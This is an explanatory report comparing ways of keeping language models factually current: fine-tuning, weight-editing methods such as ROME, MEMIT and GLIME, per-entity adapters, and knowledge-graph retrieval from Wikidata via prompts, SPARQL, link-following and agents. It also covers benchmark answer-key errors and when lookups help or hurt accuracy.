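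Checking the facts beforehand could still cost far more than any of this. At the archive's budgeted rate of $2 per fact, checking a million facts by hand would cost $2 million.

Training a new model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens would take 5,000 times as much computing as the basic job, or about $13 million. Nobody would pay that just to add a million facts, but developers regularly train new models for other reasons, and including the facts in recent web text adds little to the cost. However, the new facts aren't available until the next release, and even then the model may not have learned a fact that appears on only one web page.

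### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning on questions and answers, seemingly the simplest way to add particular facts to a model, can damage the ones it already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with questions made from Wikidata triples. They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

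The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on separate test questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes through the training set. By then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. The drop was clearest on facts the original model had answered reliably, from 95.6% to 55.8%.

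Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted test accuracy fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning new facts therefore did about as much harm as practising known ones did good. Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to add them.

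Later work found a better remedy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on smaller open models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Ordinary fine-tuning cost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on other facts that the model had known. The team then tried self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model after one pass of training on known facts and uses it as a reference. The rest of the training minimises

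$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}},$$

where the first term measures errors on the training answers and the second measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the saved copy. The weight $\lambda$, which sets the balance between them, was 1. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the network's attention layers, which combine information from different words, also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

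Gekhman and colleagues had suspected that learning unknown facts taught the model a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested another explanation, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. They taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names like Bergadena, a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while with random codes the loss was never more than 4 points. With 10,000 facts, partly realistic names caused intermediate losses. A general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in every case, so interference explains these results better.

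This is a problem for anyone adding real long-tail facts, because obscure villages have names like those of other villages. Self-distillation might prevent most of the damage, but the reported tests used at most about 10,000 new facts, far fewer than a million. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on the training questions, so their scores don't show whether the models could answer reworded or reversed ones.

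### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Direct editing tries to find the weights that matter for one fact and change only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, ROME. To find out where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalled a fact, they ran it three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

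1. They let the model complete the sentence normally, with "Seattle", and saved its internal signals.
2. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the right answer much less likely.
3. They kept the noise but restored one saved signal at a time, to see which ones brought the right answer back.

The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single signal in a middle layer, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each word's signal separately.

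ROME treats $W$, a table of weights in one such module, as a lookup table. The signal for the subject is a key, $k$, and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value, $v$, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for a value that makes it answer "Paris". It then calculates the change to $W$ that links the Space Needle's key to this value while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

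Changing many facts this way, one after another, soon damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which calculates thousands of changes together and spreads them over several layers. In each layer it looks for new weights $W'$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{old facts}} \lVert W'k - v \rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{new facts}} \lVert W'k - v \rVert^2.$$

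The first sum penalises changes to existing facts, and the second penalises failure to store the new ones. Nobody has a complete list of the facts a model stores, so MEMIT estimates the first sum from a sample of signals.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" describes using a method called MEMIT to make 10,000 edits at once to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model gave the right answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, and for 89.7% when the prompt was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, falling from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with the ROME method, the model got only 21.0% of the edited facts and 0.9% of the unrelated ones right.

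MEMIT is subject to the reversal curse, so a developer has to edit a fact and its reverse separately. It also accepts only one object for each subject and relation in a set of edits. A developer can replace the name of a village's former mayor with the new mayor's, but can't use the same relation to store both names with their dates, as a Wikidata editor would.

### Tests closer to real use

High scores like MEMIT's came from tests that gave the edited models a lot of help. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, then asked the question again. On average, the model answered correctly after only 38.5% of the edits, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

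The usual tests of edited models supplied the correct beginning of the answer at each step, so one wrong word couldn't lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the correct length, so they missed any errors after that point. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, produced "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison using ROME on Llama 3, a language model acting as judge accepted 95.4% of answers when they were cut to the correct length, but only 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own.

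Results were far worse after 1,000 edits in a row, with an average success rate of 9.3% across methods and models. A form of fine-tuning reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. But the fine-tuned models kept their earlier answers to at most 20% of unrelated questions, and in one case to 0.4%. GRACE, a method that stores changes outside the original weights, left all unrelated answers intact but produced the new fact correctly no more than 2.2% of the time.

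### Long series of edits in 2026

Researchers have since made long series of edits much less destructive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing facts, failed after about 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. They traced the failure to edits being computed without accounting for earlier ones, which lets the worst-case size of the accumulated change grow in proportion to the number of edits. They derived a rule that keeps a running record of past keys and, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights after each edit as making all the edits so far in one batch.

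Other methods have reached 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that two of the most durable, UltraEdit and RLEdit, both rescale the training signal from each edit using the average and spread of all the signals so far. The edited models collapsed without this step. When it was included, later edits worked better in a model that had already received the earlier ones, presumably because the running averages had become more accurate. Models that don't collapse can still lose earlier edits. In a series of the same length, *HiEdit* (2026) found that models edited with existing methods began to lose earlier edits and general knowledge significantly after 5,000 edits.

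GLIME has some of the best results on freely written answers. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) tested it on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. GLIME retrains the model on a few earlier edits along with each new one. It also trains the model to prefer good answers when responding to unrelated requests, and steers each change away from the directions that earlier edits used. With GLIME, Llama 3.1 gave the new answer 83.0% of the time on one set of edits, compared with 60.4% with AlphaEdit. When the question was reworded, it gave the new answer 80.0% of the time with GLIME. On a second set of edits, it gave the new answer only 67.0% of the time.

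The side effects were still substantial. For preserving the model's behaviour on unrelated questions, GLIME scored 0.379 out of 1 on the first set and 0.133 on the second. The model's score for following instructions fell from 53.2% to 48.6%. GLIME took about 9 seconds per edit on one GPU, while the other methods took 2.6 to 27.8 seconds.

Repeated edits to one subject may cause trouble much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for editing several facts about the same subject. The method's overall score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. A village's entry in a graph could easily need that many changes over the years.

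### Facts that should change too

If a village elects a new mayor, the answer to "Which party does the mayor belong to?" may change as well. In a graph, a query can follow the link from the village to the new mayor and from there to the party, so one edit is enough. An edited language model often gives the new mayor's name but still answers the party question as if the old mayor were in office.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested several editing methods and found that they often failed to update the facts implied by an edit. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), questions that needed two steps were the hardest, and results generally got worse as the number of steps rose. The problem persists in 2026. GLIME more than doubled AlphaEdit's score on questions with several steps, but only from 7.9% to 18.4%. Some of those failures may have nothing to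 do with editing, since small models can struggle to combine two facts even when they knew both without being edited.

In the 2023 test, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) develops that approach with a method that looks up the new fact and makes the model's old answer less likely.

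### One adapter for each entity

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so new facts can't overwrite old ones. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, made a separate adapter for each of 150 films in a knowledge graph. They trained each adapter on text made from the film's triples and on eight questions, then tested it on other questions about the same film. On relations with a single answer, such as director or release year, accuracy rose from 0.7% for the base model, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, to 25.0% with the right adapter loaded.

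Pulici and colleagues also asked whether software could choose a useful adapter by similarity. For 30 films, they removed the right adapter and had the software pick the most similar of 120 others, either by comparing the question with the text about each film or by comparing the adapters' weights. The first method found related films, some by the same director, but neither method did better than using no adapter. This is unsurprising, because there is no reason for an adapter trained on one film to contain another film's release year.

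The experiment therefore shows that a similar film's adapter can't replace the right one, but not that software would fail to find the right one if it were available. As Pulici and colleagues point out, most of the questions name the film, so ordinary entity linking would often work. But the team identified films only by title and had to leave out those that shared one. Adapters made from two films with the same title often couldn't reproduce even the answers in their training data. The two novels called *Choke* would cause the same problem.

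Adapters also take up far more space than triples. Each one was 10.4 MiB, about 58,000 times the size of the text it typically encoded, which was 188 bytes. Adapters for a million entities would need about 10 TiB, while the text would fit in less than 200 megabytes. Supplying the text with a question would add only about 60 tokens to the prompt. Adapters make more sense for entities that have long descriptions, seldom change and are often asked about, which rules out most of the long tail.

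### Updating 2,000 mayors

The table compares updating a language model with updating Wikidata for the country with 10,000 municipalities and about 2,000 new mayors a year. It uses the assumptions above, including 100 repetitions of each fact for training. Delays are counted from when somebody has found and checked the new mayor's name.

| Route | Cost of 2,000 changes | Delay | Main difficulty |
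|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, by hand | $6,700 of people's time | Minutes per change | Keeping up with the work |
| New 70-billion-parameter model | $13 million of computing for any number of facts | Until the next release | Rare facts may not stick |
| More training or fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model | $5 of computing, or about $50 with old text mixed in | Hours, plus testing | Forgetting |
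| GLIME edits to an 8-billion-parameter model | 5 GPU-hours | Seconds per edit, plus testing | Implied facts and damage to other answers |
| Adapters for a 2-billion-parameter model | 20 GiB of storage, plus training | A short training run each, plus testing | Low accuracy |

The model looks cheaper than Wikidata only because the table includes people's time for Wikidata and computing for the model. In either case, somebody has to find each new mayor and check the source, which costs about the same. To update the model, they also have to write the result in a form that the training or editing software can use, which for most editing methods is a subject, a relation and an object. That is nearly all the work of updating a graph, and a bot could add the same list to Wikidata for very little money.

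If the developer made the edits one at a time with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model would reach its breaking point in about a year. The developer could instead keep the original weights and, each month, apply all the changes since release to them as one batch. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this could work for about five years, or 10,000 changes. Most developers would have released a new model by then.

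Confirming the changes takes more work for a language model than for a knowledge graph. A program can read 2,000 Wikidata statements back and compare them with the list. Testing a model on the same number of facts with a test like WikiProfile's, which has four questions per fact and eight responses to each, would mean grading 64,000 responses. The developer would then have to test facts implied by the new ones and a broad sample of unrelated facts. Testing a sample of the new facts takes less work, but it shows only what share the model has learned. If a model learned 90% of a million new facts, the developer would have to ask about all of them to find the 100,000 it had missed.

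Knowledge graphs and language models differ even more in how facts are deleted. An editor can remove a false statement from Wikidata, and it soon disappears from query results, although it stays in the edit history. Deleting an adapter is also easy, and it removes the fact as long as the fact wasn't already in the base model. But a fact in a model's main weights has no separate entry to delete. Further training or editing may stop the model from giving the old answer, but the fact can stay encoded even when the model fails to recall it, and a differently worded question might bring it back. The surest way to remove it is to delete every document that reveals the fact and train a new model, which would again cost $13 million.

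## How is a graph connected to a language model, and what does that gain?

A developer can connect a knowledge graph to a language model in four main ways. Software can look up triples and add them to the prompt. Alternatively, the model can write a SPARQL query, follow links from one entity to the next, or work as an agent that searches, reads the results and tries again. Finding the right triples is the hard part. In one test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54% to 85% when researchers gave it exactly the triples it needed, but only to 60% when it had to find them by following links.

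### One question about an obscure botanist

Suppose someone asks in which county the botanist Ada Pellworth was born. She, her village and the identifiers beginning with Q999 are invented, but the relation numbers are Wikidata's own. The graph contains these triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Pellworth (Q999000001) | occupation (P106) | botanist |
| Ada Pellworth (Q999000001) | place of birth (P19) | Netherscombe (Q999000002) |
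| Netherscombe (Q999000002) | located in (P131) | Dorset |

The graph has entries for a botanist called Ada Pellworth and a better-known actress of the same name. A closed-book model was probably trained on too little text about the botanist to give her county, and may give the actress's instead. No single triple links the botanist to Dorset, the correct county, so finding it in the graph takes two steps.

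### Putting triples in the prompt

In the simplest design, entity-linking software matches the name in the question to Q999000001, fetches the triples about her and adds them to the prompt. The language model then answers in a single call. This works even if its training data never mentioned Pellworth, because the model only has to read the triples in the prompt.

If the software picks the actress, the model will receive the wrong triples and give a wrong answer that seems to have a source. The software may also fetch too little. If it takes only the triples with Pellworth as their subject, the prompt will mention Netherscombe but not Dorset, and the model will have to rely on its training for the location of an obscure village. Also fetching the triples about every linked entity would solve that problem here, but a well-connected entity such as a country could add thousands of irrelevant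 triples.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, measured how well this design could work if the software always fetched the right triples. They used a language model to write 10,787 questions from Wikidata, most of which need at least two steps, and kept a question only if a SPARQL query returned the expected answer. On the 1,079 test questions, GPT-4o answered 54.2% correctly from memory and 84.9% when the prompt included the triples behind the question. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gained far more, rising from 12.3% to 73.8%, which is higher than the much larger GPT-4o scored from memory.

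### Writing a query

A model can also translate the question into SPARQL and let the database find the answer:

```
SELECT ?county WHERE {
  wd:Q999000001 wdt:P19 ?birthplace .
  ?birthplace wdt:P131 ?county .
}
```

The prefix `wd:` marks an entity, `wdt:` marks a relation, and a question mark shows a gap for the database to fill. The query finds Pellworth's birthplace, then the place that contains it. Queries are especially useful for counting or sorting, because the database can go through thousands of entries that the model then doesn't have to read.

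This query works only if Wikidata places the village directly in its county. If an editor has placed Netherscombe in a district, and the district in Dorset, the query will return the district. A safer query would follow the "located in" relation as many times as necessary and keep only counties. Writing it requires knowledge of how Wikidata arranges places. According to Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, which describes tools for connecting models to the graph, many models can write valid SPARQL but often lack this kind of knowledge.

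WikiSP was an early system of this type. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write queries for Wikidata. They doubted that a model could memorise thousands of relation numbers, so they had it write names such as "place_of_birth", which software then converted to numbers. This raised accuracy by 2 percentage points. A separate entity linker supplied the identifiers of people and places, and accuracy fell by 9 points without it.

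WikiSP answered 65.5% of the test questions correctly. On a separate set of 454 questions, it scored 75.6%, while GPT-3 gave complete and correct answers to 66.4% from memory. The questions came from popular Google searches, and Xu and colleagues had dropped those that Wikidata could not answer.

They also calculated that combining the two systems would cut the share of wrong answers from 7.1% for GPT-3 alone to 3.7%. In the combined system, GPT-3 supplies a guess, labelled as such, whenever WikiSP fails. The software can detect a failure only if the query returns nothing, so users have to notice and reject any wrong answers the query returns. The share would fall to 3.7% only if users always did this, which is unlikely when they know nothing about the person in the question.

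Xu and colleagues examined the 111 questions that WikiSP got wrong on that set. Entity linking errors caused 35% of the failures, and choosing the wrong relation caused 17%. Another 18% were acceptable answers or queries that did not match the reference. When the model gave a name instead of an identifier and several entries matched, the software chose the most popular one. That rule suits popular searches, but it would select the actress when the question was about the botanist.

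WikiSP also did worse than GPT-3 on 50 questions that were more complicated, answering 38% correctly compared with 62%. Storing a fact in the graph helps little if the model can't write the query to retrieve it.

### Following links

Think-on-Graph avoids the need to write a whole query at once. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, a different team from the one behind Head-to-Tail, had the model choose its way through the graph while software did the lookups. For the botanist, it would work like this:

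1. The model picks out "Ada Pellworth" as the starting point, and software finds her entry.
2. The software lists the relations in the entry. The model keeps up to three that look useful, including "place of birth".
3. The software follows those relations, and the model keeps up to three of the entities it reaches, including Netherscombe.
4. The model judges whether it has enough information. It doesn't yet, so steps 2 and 3 start again from Netherscombe and lead to Dorset.
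5. If three rounds don't produce enough information, the model answers from memory.

With a limit of $N$ paths and $D$ rounds, this takes at most

$$2ND + D + 1$$

calls to the model, which comes to 22 when both limits are three. The team tried replacing the model's choices with a cheap comparison of wording, which needs only four calls. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points on one set of questions and 15 on another.

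Think-on-Graph was more accurate than closed-book answering. On WebQSP, a set of Google search questions with answers from Freebase, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.3% to 82.6% and ChatGPT's from 62.2% to 76.2%. On a set of questions for Wikidata, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 42.9% to 50.2%. Accuracy also depended on which graph was used. On 1,000 WebQSP questions, ChatGPT scored 76.2% with Freebase and 68.6% with Wikidata, partly because the questions were written for Freebase.

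The model can sometimes fill a gap in the graph from its own memory. In one example, the graph did not record Australia's majority party but did name Anthony Albanese as prime minister, and the model supplied his party from memory. This makes it harder to tell where an answer came from, because an answer from memory has no provenance, even if the system is connected to a graph. Jiashuo Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the correct answers they analyzed relied on the model's memory alone and about 7% combined memory with the graph.

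The main weakness of following links is that the model has to discard paths before it knows where they lead. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about which of a singer's songs won a certain award. From the singer's entry, all the songs look equally relevant. If there are 200 and the model keeps three at random, the winning song has a 1.5% chance of being among them. The paper's method looks several steps ahead and uses what it finds, such as the award, to decide which nearby triples to keep.

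An obscure person is a good starting point for such a search because their entry has few relations, so the model can keep most of them. The search is much harder in the other direction. If the question describes a botanist born in Dorset without naming her, the model has to start from Dorset and choose among thousands of linked people and places.

### Searching, reading and trying again

An agent could search for "Ada Pellworth", see two entries, read both descriptions and choose the botanist. If the "located in" relation led to a district, the agent could then look up the district. It can therefore recover from mistakes that would make a single query fail, but it can also repeat searches, stop too early or lose track of what it has found.

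*GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) combined this approach with query writing. The model searches for entities and relations and runs trial queries before writing the final one. Unlike WikiSP, it needs no special training, and it achieved the best results to date on several sets of Wikidata questions.

In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) investigated why agents still fail. They suspected that search results were overwhelming the models. One lookup can return thousands of links, and an ordinary agent puts these results into the model's context, the text it has to process at every step. They tested an alternative that keeps the results in the memory of a Python program. The model writes code that searches the graph, filters the results and prints only the parts it needs to read.

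Both versions could use the same 13 functions, which search for names, list statements and links, and look up sources. The functions worked on a frozen copy of Wikidata from February 2026 with about 48 million entities. Half of the 100 questions named an entity and asked for one fact about it. The other half were multi-hop questions, which describe the subject indirectly, so the model has to identify several unnamed things to reach the answer.

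To write a multi-hop question, the team started from a known answer and replaced names with descriptions. One question began with a race that took place at the Circuit de Monaco and was part of the 1986 Formula One championship. The next version replaced the circuit's name with two conditions:

- (?race, location, ?venue)
- (?race, part of, 1986 Formula One World Championship)
- (?venue, instance of, street circuit)
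- (?venue, sport, auto racing)

After ten such replacements, the question involved 16 relations. Its clues included the driver who won that season's Belgian race and an award that Jackie Stewart had also won. The question was how many laps the Monaco race had, and the answer was 78. At each stage, software checked that only one entity in the graph fitted the description and that more than one would fit if any new condition were removed.

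Two models answered the questions both ways. The number of graph calls is the average for a multi-hop question.

| Model | Where results went | Single-fact questions correct | Multi-hop questions correct | Total correct | Graph calls | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Model's context | 40 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 49 | 13 | $0.005 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Program's memory | 42 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 61 | 15,575 | $0.013 |
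| Qwen3.8-27B | Model's context | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 | 45 | $0.025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Program's memory | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 74 | 620 | $0.04 |

Keeping results in the program's memory helped mainly with finding the right entity. GPT-6 Luna's searches reached the entity that a multi-hop question described in 35 of 50 cases, up from 17, and Qwen's did so in 39, up from 27. Once they had reached it, GPT-6 Luna answered correctly about half the time and Qwen about three-quarters of the time, whichever version they used, so the models had not become better at interpreting the evidence.

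Chenene and colleagues take this as support for their idea that poor handling of evidence limits long searches. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the program also made searching much easier. A short Python loop can check thousands of entities, and GPT-6 Luna made over a thousand times as many graph calls as before while processing only slightly more text. The model might have done almost as well with the same searches and only a brief summary of the results in its context. The program could also call the model separately to read selected passages, which the ordinary agent could not do. A test with equal numbers of graph calls would help separate these effects.

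Some of Qwen's gain may come from avoiding empty replies. Eight of its multi-hop runs as an ordinary agent ended with an empty reply, and it gained eight correct answers on those questions when it used the program. GPT-6 Luna always gave an answer, so this can't explain its gain. The margins of error are also wide because there were only 100 questions. If the runs are treated as independent, the margins are about 14 points for GPT-6 Luna's gain of 12 and 13 points for Qwen's gain of 14. The true margins are probably narrower, since both versions were given the same questions.

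The team built the questions from the graph, so, as with Head-to-Tail, the scores do not indicate the graph's coverage. The team also told the models that an answer existed and to keep going until they found it, so the test does not show whether they would abstain when a fact was missing. The results compare two ways of using a graph, but they do not show how much the graph itself added because there was no closed-book comparison.

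A graph can contain a fact and still fail to get it to the user. The models failed to find between 8% and 20% of the single facts, even though the graph contained them all and each question named its subject. The test included obscure entities, but Chenene and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

The team also released 10,235 records of successful searches, which developers can use to train other models. None of the records ends with "no answer" or with several valid answers. A model trained only on these records could learn to keep searching for an answer that isn't there, which would be a problem for questions about obscure people.

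### Public connections to Wikidata

Developers can get some of this from the Wikidata Embedding Project, a free service that Wikimedia Deutschland launched in October 2025 to search Wikidata by meaning. An embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that entries with similar meanings get similar vectors. Someone who had forgotten Ada Pellworth's name could search for a woman from Dorset who studied mosses. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), the service combines vector search with ordinary keyword search, which is better for exact names. At launch it supported English, French and Arabic.

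The team had converted only 30 million entries for the service, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025), which is about a quarter of the 119 million in Wikidata at the time. If the team started with better-known entries, someone like Pellworth would probably be missing from the search even though her entry was in the graph.

*Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses the vector search to find relevant entries, but then has to call a separate Wikidata service to get the triples.

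A language model can use the search through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Saadé (2025), who manages the project, describes a Wikidata connection that lets a model search by meaning or keyword, explore relations and run SPARQL queries. One aim is to stop models from inventing identifiers. A model would look up the botanist's identifier, Q999000001, instead of guessing one that might belong to somebody else.

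Another MCP connection, from the company Professional Wiki, can also add and change statements. In *Use Wikidata and Wikibase with AI*, De Dauw warns that an AI assistant may choose the wrong relation or duplicate an existing entry, and advises users to review each batch of edits before continuing.

There is little evidence of how much these services improve answers. Wikimedia Deutschland says they can reduce hallucinations, but its announcement gives no measurements. IBM's *Making open knowledge Gen-AI-ready* reports that queries became 30 times faster and that build time fell by 90%, but IBM owns the company that supplied the database, and faster queries don't show that the answers are right. The closest test, by Chenene and colleagues, used similar tools on a private copy of the graph. An agent that sent the public servers 15,575 calls per question would add to the automated traffic that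 already strains them.

### Errors in the test questions

Many of the published gains were measured on the question set WebQSP and a harder set based on it, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). About 30 papers on connecting graphs and language models used one or both between 2023 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues checked the quality of 16 such sets, using a sample of more than 1,000 questions and answers. Two reviewers examined each one, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged only 52% of the WebQSP sample and 49.3% of the CWQ sample to be correct. The average for all 16 sets was 57%. The WebQSP figure has a margin of error of about 10 points because the sample had only 100 questions.

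Some reference answers are wrong. WebQSP's answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Others are out of date, such as one that gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some questions are too vague to have one answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living, since several well-known people and fictional characters have that name. Strict scoring also rejects correct answers in a different form, such as "Germany" when the reference is "Federal Republic of Germany".

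These flaws don't affect all systems equally. A system that looks up Peru's president in Freebase, which closed about a decade ago, will find Humala and be marked right, while a model that names a later president will be marked wrong. A system that copies names from the graph is also more likely to match the reference word for word. Both effects make the gain from adding a graph look larger than it is. Wrong reference answers, such as "2005" for a place, probably hurt both kinds of system, unless one has learned the question set's mistakes from its training questions.

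The results of Hong and colleagues show how uncertain the true gain can be. On WebQSP, GPT-4o scored 66.1% from memory and 89.7% with their method, a gain of about 24 points. If 52% of the questions are sound, nearly 38 of the 89.7 points must have come from faulty questions, even if the model answered every sound one correctly. The whole gain could in principle have come from the faulty questions, with a rise of 49 points on them, or from the sound ones, with a rise of 45 points. Without separate scores for the two groups, it is impossible to tell which is closer to the truth.

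Even a question set with accurate answers can be a poor test of what a graph adds. The reviewers found 98.7% of the answers in a sample from FreebaseQA correct, but GPT-4o could answer 90.4% of its questions from memory, so a perfect graph system could have added less than 10 points.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their Wikidata questions to avoid these problems, and they checked 300 by hand and found 96% correct. Think-on-Graph raised GPT-4o's accuracy on this set from 54.2% to 59.9%, a gain of 5.7 points, compared with 15 points for GPT-4 on WebQSP. The questions, the graph and the model all differ, so cleaner answers may explain only part of the difference between these gains. The set also starts from Wikipedia's list of its most important articles, which favours subjects that models remember well. Graphs could help more with people like Ada Pellworth, whom a closed-book model knows very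 little about, provided the graph contains the answer and the system can find it.

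## When does adding a graph help, and when is text search better?

Looking up a fact helps most when a model probably doesn't know it and the software can probably find it. In one test of rare facts, triples from Wikidata raised GPT-3.5's score from 32% to 70%, while passages from Wikipedia raised it only to 42%. But every question in that test had an answer in Wikidata. General graphs often lack rare facts, and text search is often the better choice when they do.

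### When a lookup does harm

A lookup can fix a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Let $p$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory. Suppose the lookup supplies the right fact, and the model uses it, on a share $s$ of questions. On a share $w$, it supplies a wrong fact and the model believes it. If $p$ is the same for all questions, whatever the lookup returns, accuracy changes by

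$$s(1-p) - wp.$$

The first term is the share of wrong answers that the lookup fixes, and the second is the share of right answers that it spoils. As an illustration, let $s$ be 60% and $w$ be 10%. If the model is right 30% of the time, it gains 42 percentage points and loses 3. If it is right 90% of the time, it gains 6 points and loses 9, so it would do better without the lookup. The lookup raises accuracy as long as

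$$p < \frac{s}{s+w},$$

which here is about 86%. Rare facts are therefore where lookups pay most, provided that the software can find them.

Real results mostly follow this pattern. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the source of PopQA, reports how many answers changed when GPT-3 also received the most relevant Wikipedia paragraph. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on samples of 500 questions. The same counts can be calculated from their scores for the model without lookups, with a lookup for every question, and with an ideal choice between the two.

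| Question set | Model | Right from memory | Fixed by lookup | Spoiled by lookup | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Llama 3.1 | 17.6% | 18.4% | 4.8% | +13.6 |
| PopQA | GPT-3 | 34% | 17% | 10% | +7 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 | 44.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% | +5.0 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 | 63.6% | 10.0% | 12.6% | −2.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.4% | −0.6 |

In the first four rows, lookups help less as the model's memory improves. MuSiQue is the exception, because lookups didn't help even though Llama 3.1 could answer very few of the questions from memory. Each question needs several facts, and a single search using the words of the question probably rarely finds them all.

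Most of the harm on PopQA came from retrieved paragraphs that didn't contain the answer. The paragraph contained the right answer for about 42% of the questions, and the published figures imply that retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy on those from about 51% to 84%. On the rest, it lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%, because GPT-3 changed about two-thirds of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only a few of its mistakes.

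### Deciding when to look something up

If lookups help with obscure subjects but hurt with famous ones, software could look up only the obscure ones. The PopQA paper tested this by setting a popularity threshold for each relation, such as author or director, and searching only when the subject's page views fell below it. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write background passages from its own memory, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the threshold, because a lookup was the better choice for nearly all their questions.

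Even a famous person can have little-known facts, so Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, counted how often Wikipedia mentions a subject together with a particular relation, as well as considering the subject's popularity. Their test set, WiTQA, has 14,837 questions. One asks where George H. W. Bush studied. GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale from memory, but switched to Texas A&M after a search returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on that university's campus. Search helped with the lesser-known novelist Ellen Litman. GPT-3.5 had guessed Stanford, but a passage about her led it to the right answer, the University of Pittsburgh.

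Keyword search did worst on rarely mentioned facts about often-mentioned subjects. Fewer than 60% of the passages it returned for these questions contained the answer, because so many other passages mention the same person. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did at least as well from memory. A graph should suit such questions better, because it stores a fact such as Bush's education under its own relation, however much else people have written about him, and his name is easy to link to the right entry.

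Maekawa and colleagues concluded that lookups generally help models of every size when both the subject and the fact are rare. Using the counts for both to decide when to search improved accuracy by up to 10.1%. They also found that GPT models, when given an unhelpful passage, often responded that it lacked the information. Some of the harm from lookups in such tests therefore comes from abstentions, which do less damage than wrong answers.

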